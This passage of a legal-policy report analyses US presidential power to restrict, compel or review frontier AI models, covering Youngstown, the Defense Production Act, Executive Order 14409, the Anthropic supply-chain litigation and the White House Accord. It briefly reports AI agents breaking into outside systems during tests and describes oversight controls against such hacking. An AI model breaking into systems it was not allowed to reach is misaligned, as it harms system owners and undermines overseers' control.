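# Executive power to restrict, seize or relocate frontier AI models, and its limits over foreign ones

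## Where a president's power over AI companies comes from

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Executive power over these models is the authority of a government's executive branch to control them and the companies that make them. In the United States, that branch consists of the president and the departments under the president.

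In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). In June the administration applied export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "an emerging system of de facto licensing" that Congress never explicitly authorised. Whether that criticism holds depends on what gives a president the power to command a private company.

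### What there is to control

A frontier model depends on several things that a government can get hold of in different ways. The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training to make the system perform well. Anyone with the weight files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, so a state may want to protect the weights from theft, keep them from leaving the country or take a copy. It may also want to stop a developer from publishing them, because once they are public, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies.

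Running a model's weights takes compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and operate their models. Compute is bulky and expensive, and customs officers can stop chips at a border. A state that controls compute can influence who trains the next model and how widely the current one runs. A government that seized the weights without the staff who made them would have the current model but no obvious way to build its successor.

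Most customers have only remote access. They send requests over the internet to the provider's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider can therefore cut off a customer or a whole country, and a government with power over the provider can order it to do so. This works only where the provider controls access to the model. Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic built for national security users, ran on partners' platforms, and Lin found that Anthropic could neither see how the Department of War used it nor enforce by technical means its usage policy, which was only a contract term.

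Anthropic held Mythos back from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people 20 hours. Governments have reason to keep such a tool away from criminals and to want it for themselves. In one meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to compel its services.

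### Executive orders

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute grants a general power to issue such orders, though presidents have issued them since George Washington. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress's research service, an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated.

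The form of a president's instruction matters much less. Trump's February instruction about Claude was a post on his social media platform, and Richards finds no clear substantive difference between executive orders, proclamations and memoranda. Under a procedure President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the budget office and the attorney general review a draft before the president signs it, but presidents have skipped those steps without legal consequence. Orders are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required AI developers to report safety test results, and Trump rescinded it in 2025.

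A president needs little authority beyond the position of chief executive to tell officials which software to use, although the First Amendment and procurement law still apply. Telling a private company what it may sell requires more. The June 2026 order on model testing does not do this. Developers choose whether to take part, and according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the order contains no penalty for those who decline and no authority to delay or block a release. Hegseth went further in February by telling contractors to drop Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. Lin held that he had no statutory authority to do so.

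### The steel mills

The leading case on a president's power over private companies began in April 1952, when the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike while American troops were fighting in Korea. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman signed an executive order directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

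The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to issue such an order. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had no statutory authority because Truman had not met those conditions. His lawyers complained that one of the procedures was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it. Black held that the president's command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep production going, and that this decision belonged to lawmakers.

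Justice Robert Jackson agreed, and courts now rely on his separate opinion more than on Black's. Presidential power, in Jackson's account, rises and falls with the position of Congress:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** Power is at its maximum, because the president has every power of the office plus all that Congress can delegate. Courts presume the action lawful, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
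- **Congress is silent.** The president has only the powers of the office, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which the two branches may share authority. Inaction by Congress can invite the president to act, and the result tends to depend on events more than on theory.
- **Congress is opposed, expressly or by implication.** Power is "at its lowest ebb". The president keeps only the powers of the office, less whatever power Congress has over the subject, and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

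Jackson put the steel seizure in his category of presidential acts that Congress opposes, because Congress had set out ways to take over plants and Truman had used none of them. Justice Tom Clark reached the same conclusion from an earlier case about ships. Congress had authorised the seizure of vessels sailing to French ports, the president had also ordered the seizure of vessels coming from them, and the Court held that the narrower statute ruled out the wider order. The three dissenters argued that Congress had voted billions for defence, and that a president who kept steel in production was carrying out that legislation. In 1981 the Court loosened Jackson's scheme, treating it as a spectrum rather than a set of separate categories.

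Suppose a president ordered officials to copy a lab's weights, claiming that national security could not wait. No statute specifically addresses the seizure of model weights, so the government would argue that Congress had left the question open. The lab would answer that this is a seizure of private property, a subject on which Congress has legislated at length. The lab probably has the better argument. Truman also claimed wartime urgency in *Youngstown*, and he lost. The government would have a stronger case if an attack were imminent, a situation Justice Harold Burton expressly left open in *Youngstown*, or if it acted against a foreign threat, where Jackson was willing to give the commander in chief the widest latitude.

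### The moves and the statutes behind them

For most purposes, then, a president needs a statute that grants the power to act. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched federal law for powers that could be used on AI developers. They found many that would help, but concluded that even together these fall short of a full system for tracking and licensing models.

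Four statutes come up repeatedly in discussions of a president's power over AI companies. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 supports controls on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out its terms. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares that act with an older and narrower defence statute.

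| Move | Statute | Trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a model before release | DPA, section 705 (gathering information) | The president considers the information necessary or appropriate to administer the Act; compelled testing is a doubtful fit | Bullock and colleagues; Ball and Frazier |
| Compel a company to serve the state | DPA, Title I (priority contracts and allocation) | National defence needs it; control of the general civilian market requires a further finding of scarcity | Richards |
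| Exclude a supplier | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Significant supply-chain risk from any person, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | National Law Review |
| Exclude a supplier, older defence route | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | National Law Review |
| Seize a plant | Selective Service Act of 1948 | A producer refuses or fails to fill an obligatory defence order in time | Supreme Court, *Youngstown* |
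| Relocate chips, models or staff | No statute made for it; the DPA's power to allocate materials, services and facilities comes nearest | National defence needs it; as of 2024 no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War | Bullock and colleagues |
| Cut off exports | ECRA, through the Export Administration Regulations | The Commerce Department requires a licence for the item or destination | Bullock and colleagues |
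| Block imports | IEEPA | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", mainly from abroad, and a foreign interest in the property | Supreme Court, *Learning Resources* |

Lawyers disagree most about the president's power to require government review of AI models. Bullock and colleagues thought the objections to Biden's reporting rule were weak, since safety testing is as much a part of making a product as any other step. But they admitted that the government had used section 705 of the Defense Production Act mostly for one-off surveys of an industry, and never for permanent reporting. Ball and Frazier consider the section a minor administrative provision and see no clear basis in it for making a company hand over a model with little direct connection to a defence programme. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because demanding a model goes much further than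 demanding information such as test results.

### How courts check the executive

A company that objects to a president's order will usually sue the department or officials carrying it out, because the Supreme Court has held that the president's own acts are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, as Richards notes. The Act lets courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency has no reasoned explanation that fits the evidence.

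In August 2026, Lin ruled that the designation was arbitrary and contrary to the statute, and that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Its lawyers conceded procedural errors and gave up their main theory, that Anthropic had a back door into systems already in use. Anthropic's broadest claim, that the administration had breached the separation of powers, failed. A company in this position may gain more by arguing that the government exceeded a particular statute than by arguing that it breached the separation of powers.

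Trump imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In *Learning Resources*, decided in February 2026, six justices held that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. They declined to define how far the power to regulate extends, so its application to foreign AI models remains open.

Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorisation from Congress. Ambiguous wording that could be read to grant the power is not enough. The Court had used similar reasoning to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan provisions, and from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people under a workplace safety law. Roberts saw no exception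 for emergency statutes, and did not think tariffs' connection to foreign affairs exempted them.

Only two justices joined him on that part. Three others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by two others, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. It is therefore uncertain how far the doctrine limits national security measures. A rule under section 705 requiring a licence for every domestic model release looks easy to challenge under the doctrine, because the power would be new and very consequential, and the text is vague. An export restriction looks much safer, because Congress clearly gave the Commerce Department authority to restrict exports.

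Judges also tend to defer to the executive's assessment of security risks. In April 2026 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case went on. The panel weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The court's final ruling in September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

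The two Anthropic rulings applied different statutes, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the judges also differed in how closely they examined the government's claims. Lin accepted that the government is owed deference, but refused to defer to a stated fear that officials' conduct contradicted. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed to conscript it as essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating a contract with the company.

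### Executive power in a parliamentary system

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, ministers sit in Parliament and hold office only while the House of Commons supports them. They act under statutes and the royal prerogative, which is what remains of the monarch's old powers and is now exercised by ministers. Courts settled in 1610 that the king could not create new offences by proclamation. In 1920 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the government could not use the prerogative to avoid paying for a London hotel the army had requisitioned during the First World War, because a statute already covered such takings and required payment. Jackson reasoned similarly about the steel seizure.

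A British government can get a new law much faster than an American president can, because it normally has a majority in the Commons. Courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In May 1940, Parliament took a single day to pass an Act that let ministers require people to place themselves, their services and their property at the state's disposal. A prime minister who wanted control of an AI company could have a new law within days, and so would have less reason than a president to stretch an old one.

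## Executive orders that ask companies to submit models for review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. No existing statute clearly lets a president require this, so the scheme is voluntary.

The voluntary order almost failed. In May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an earlier draft, but the signing fell through after a few last-minute calls, even though the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, while the signed order asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier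 version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker saw the cut as a sign that the White House considered the review harmful to competitiveness. The firm reasoned that giving up two thirds of the 90 days would have been a real loss if officials had expected to do important safety work in that time.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defence against hacking. Agencies must strengthen their own systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In section 3, which covers the review of models, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework.

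The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order's only criterion is advanced cyber capability, which the agencies measure with classified benchmarks. Under the order's wording, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold in advance.

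Any developer may take part. The order does not define "developer", set a minimum size or exclude foreign companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, and can then give officials access to it under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so they can fix their own weaknesses.

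The order allows an access period of up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. Those partners may then have privileged access indefinitely, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. A lab that gave the government a model on 1 March could pass it to selected banks by 31 March, and the order sets no date for releasing it to everyone else. Officials who help choose the partners could therefore influence the market for much longer than a month, but, as Just Security adds, only while the industry cooperates.

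Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer who never contacts the government breaks no rule, which is the main difference from Biden's reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110.

The disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to. It covers only section 3, while section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a lab that thought officials were running a licensing system in breach of section 3(c) could not sue on that ground alone. It would have to show that they had broken a statute or the Constitution.

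### Carrying out the order in private

The White House has disclosed little of the follow-up to the order. On 14 July it announced "Gold Eagle", a clearing house for software flaws found by AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Later that month it sent the AI labs a draft of the voluntary framework for comment. It finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. Under the order, only the benchmarking and the threshold are classified, but an official told Axios that the unclassified status of the rest "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

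Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended meetings at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not explain the last two terms. During the review, companies keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), in September, reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and were in effect working from memory. One source described the definition of a frontier model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

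The framework also excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a large gap for a security measure because nobody can recall published weights. The exclusion also leaves out the strongest Chinese models. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Another source says companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", a motive Chinese labs don't have.

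On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, they accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to prove, because a lab that suspected officials of delaying its model while clearing a rival's would have no published standard to compare the two decisions with.

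Neither the government nor a company has to disclose a review's result, or even that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive".

Government testing of unreleased models predated the June order. By May, five major labs had agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 evaluations, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The order's main additions were to have the NSA decide which models matter and to give the government a part in choosing who gets them early.

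### The White House Accord

Pressure on the White House had grown by September, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests and the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of commitments and one of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

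The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the chance that a model hacks into systems it should not reach.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
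4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Government officials examine the model under the June order, while under the Accord companies examine themselves and hire auditors who report to the companies' boards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. The signatories deferred the question of whether to turn the measures into law.

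On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. A company that misses either date faces no official sanction, but, unlike under the August framework, it would have broken a public promise with a date that anyone can check.

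The Accord could still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expects that such commitments may shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a signatory skipped its audit and its model then damaged someone's systems, the victim's lawyers would probably cite the Accord as evidence of carelessness. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

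Trump signed a companion order the same day, Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, and for now both terms have the same legal meaning. The order started a 60-day process for drafting a new statutory definition, but only Congress can adopt one. In October Trump called people who keep using the old term "THE ENEMY" but named no penalty.

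### How voluntary the review is

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best public test of whether review is "voluntary" in practice. On 26 June, five weeks before the government finished the framework, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first preview the model to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

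The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a series of steps, taken together, lets the president decide which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public does. On 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied its export controls to Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a delay it did not want. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries about favouritism. For example, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

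Defenders of the scheme can answer that the companies agreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, Fortune (2026) reported, and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework. They also had their own reasons to agree. Ball and Frazier argued before Trump signed the order that a lab has a strong interest in avoiding headlines about a cyberattack that followed an untested release, and that a short voluntary review could prevent a mandatory one.

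They also argued for speed. Labs learn what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it, many of whom, such as small businesses and local election offices, are badly prepared. Under existing law, CAISI could test a model and pass its findings to the government's cybersecurity agency, which could pay for help with defences if a serious incident was imminent. However, their proposal of two or three weeks of testing by CAISI, with publicly disclosed evaluations, was narrower than the version the White House adopted.

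The fact that labs agreed to testing is good evidence that they wanted it, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6, since Altman said openly that OpenAI had planned something else. The Center for American Progress infers the pressure on OpenAI from the timing and cites no threat from any official. OpenAI had worked with government testers since 2024 and might have accepted a short delay without Anthropic's example.

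Jones Walker objects that the framework looks like oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". That is true of Executive Order 14409 taken alone. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could restrict a model under export law, and section 5 of the order leaves that power intact, so a developer that receives a request from the White House has to consider both the order and the export power. The label "de facto licensing" therefore seems fair for the events of June and July, when a company waited for official approval before a broad launch. It is harder to apply to the framework since August, because nobody outside knows whether officials have used it to delay anything. The informal system is worse for companies than a real licence in one respect, because a court can review an agency's refusal of a licence, while a company that agrees to wait has little to appeal against.

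### What Congress would have to add

Congress would have to give an agency the power to stop a release, in terms clear enough to survive the major questions doctrine, to turn requests into a lawful system of approval. It would also have to decide what standard a model must meet and how a developer could contest a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but would require disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It wants those safeguards to apply whatever authority the president uses. Otherwise, an administration could avoid them by returning to export controls.

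*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*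 (2026). This power is for emergencies, and most releases would not need permission. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Such a law would have required OpenAI to wait in June, which it did voluntarily.

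The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is its only Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither the June order nor the Accord gives the government a similar power.

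None of the three offers the speed that supporters of the voluntary approach value. In September Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, was still hoping for a first committee hearing in November. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, whereas the government's informal review of GPT-5.6 delayed the model's broad launch by 12 days.

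## Forcing an AI company to serve the government

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act expressly allows the president to make companies take on work for the government, so it is the obvious statute to use against an unwilling AI company.

The Defense Production Act defines national defence broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the term means "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, some aid to foreign countries and "any directly related activity". Congress later added emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An order for AI to defend the power grid against hackers could therefore qualify, even if the military never used the model. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production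 Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

### What each title allows

The Act now has three titles, numbered I, III and VII.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers to compel companies. Under the priority power, the president can require that work on a defence contract "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order", according to the statutory text on FindLaw. To secure that priority, the president can make "any person he finds to be capable" accept the contract, which procurement officials call a rated order. Under the allocation power, the president can distribute materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as seems necessary for national defence.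 For example, a priority order could move the Navy ahead of a bank in a cloud provider's queue, while an allocation could reserve a third of the provider's chips for defence work.

Agencies use priority orders all the time, but allocation is much rarer. The government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Bullock and colleagues found no use of it since the Cold War, though the Congressional Research Service says FEMA, the federal emergency agency, allocated scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

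Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, whereas Richards applies them only to control of the general civilian market. Richards's reading fits better with the routine use of priority orders.

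Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Companies can refuse these offers, so Title III does not compel them to cooperate. The government has stretched the title's terms. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the defence department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under section 303, which does not explicitly mention buying shares. A president could plausibly use Title III to pay for a data centre that reserved capacity for the military.

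Title VII contains definitions and several powers. One lets the president demand information from companies, with a fine of up to $10,000 for refusing, and the government must keep most of what it collects confidential. Another lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government. Trump used it in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* says the appeal is that the firms can collaborate in ways that might otherwise look anti-competitive. AI companies that worry about antitrust suits over joint safety standards might want a similar agreement, if the president were willing to tie their standards to national defence.

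### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended that deadline to 11 December in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September. The Act was therefore still in force in early December, but most of it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that another stopgap funding law was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March. The DPA would need its own extension in that law, as it had in September.

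Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements, but the priority, allocation and information powers are not among them. If Congress missed the December deadline, a new threat to compel an AI company under Title I would have no statutory basis until lawmakers acted.

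A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the expiring powers for longer, to 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), proposed in June, would add it to the annual defence bill. The act would let a president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That is a low barrier, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did before imposing his tariffs.

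### Biden's reporting order

President Biden was the first to use the DPA to regulate frontier models. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on Title VII to make companies report on their training of very large models, the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and their handling of the model weights. The main threshold for reporting was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

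Republicans called Biden's reporting requirement overreach. Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president collect information needed for "the enforcement or the administration of" the Act, and the legal objection was that it was unclear which DPA programme the reports served. Biden also wanted continuing reports instead of the usual one-off surveys, and the risks they covered were often civilian. Bullock and colleagues thought these objections were weak.

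The order's defenders seem to have the stronger argument on one-off reports. Officials who may need to buy frontier models or protect infrastructure from them have an ordinary reason to ask what the models can do. Permanent reporting is harder to justify as a way of administering the DPA. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the order makes it harder for a company resisting a later demand to claim that the DPA does not reach AI at all. But a duty to answer questions under Title VII is a weak precedent for a duty to do work under Title I.

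### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted his department's terms by 27 February. The department had agreed to a contract that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, however, Hegseth had ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include, within 180 days, standard language allowing "any lawful use".

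Hegseth did not publicly set out a legal theory. The next day, Rozenshtein inferred from press reports that Hegseth had Title I in mind, and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of the Act. The strength of such an order would depend on what it told Anthropic to do.

### Serving the government first

Suppose the National Security Agency wanted Claude to look for flaws in military software when Anthropic had no spare computing capacity. The government could place a rated order, which would require Anthropic to answer the agency's requests before those of its commercial customers. The government would argue that the request is a contract or order, that the president deems it necessary for national defence, and that Anthropic can perform it because it sells the same service to other customers.

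Rozenshtein considers this use of the Act well established, including for software and IT services. The two sides' dispute in February was not about this use.

Anthropic's best objection would apply only to a large order. If the government took so much capacity that most businesses lost access to Claude, the company could argue that officials were really controlling the civilian market and had to make the scarcity findings first. Officials could probably make those findings, because chips are scarce and any capacity the military uses is unavailable to others.

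Priority also does not normally change the price or other conditions of sale. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the department directs otherwise. A government that used only the priority power might therefore be served first but still be subject to Anthropic's usage policy.

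### Serving it on the government's terms

Hegseth most likely meant to demand the same Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue for this demand in two ways.

The government could use the priority power again. It could argue that Claude without a usage policy is an existing product, because the weights and capabilities are the same, and that Title I therefore lets the president make a capable company accept the order. The regulation on established terms is an obstacle, but the Commerce Department can override it, so the company's protection depends on the same executive branch that is making the demand.

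The government could avoid the regulation by using the allocation power. Claude is a service, the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary, and one condition could be that the supplier permits every lawful military use. This is probably the government's strongest argument, because the text places almost no limit on the conditions.

Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells. It does not offer anyone a version of Claude for use in autonomous weapons, so the government would be asking for a new product, and the DPA does not clearly require companies to supply one. The regulations also support this argument, since by default a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

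Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 survey of federal powers over AI, who observed that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, is warier of that language, describing it as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

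Judge Lin found in the later lawsuit that the usage policy on Claude Gov was only a contract term, which weakens the claim that Claude's restrictions are part of the product. If deleting a paragraph from a contract leaves the software unchanged, it is hard to call the result a different product.

Anthropic may do better by contesting the meaning of "allocate". When officials rationed aluminium in the 1950s, they were deciding who got a scarce metal. In February 2026 the department already had Claude but lacked permission to use it for certain purposes, and allocating a scarce supply does not obviously create permission. A court that read the word in light of its history could reject the government's argument without saying anything about AI.

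The company could also argue that the government did not need Claude on these terms, because other leading labs had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The argument is weaker in court than it sounds, because the Act lets the president judge what is necessary.

The major questions doctrine gives Anthropic only modest help against this demand, because the DPA explicitly authorises the president to direct parts of the economy. The doctrine would apply more strongly if the president used the same wording to rewrite every AI company's usage policies at once.

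### Retraining the model

A more extreme order would require Anthropic to train a version of Claude that no longer refused certain tasks. That would change the model's weights, so the result would be much harder to call an existing product.

The government's best argument runs through the Act's definitions:

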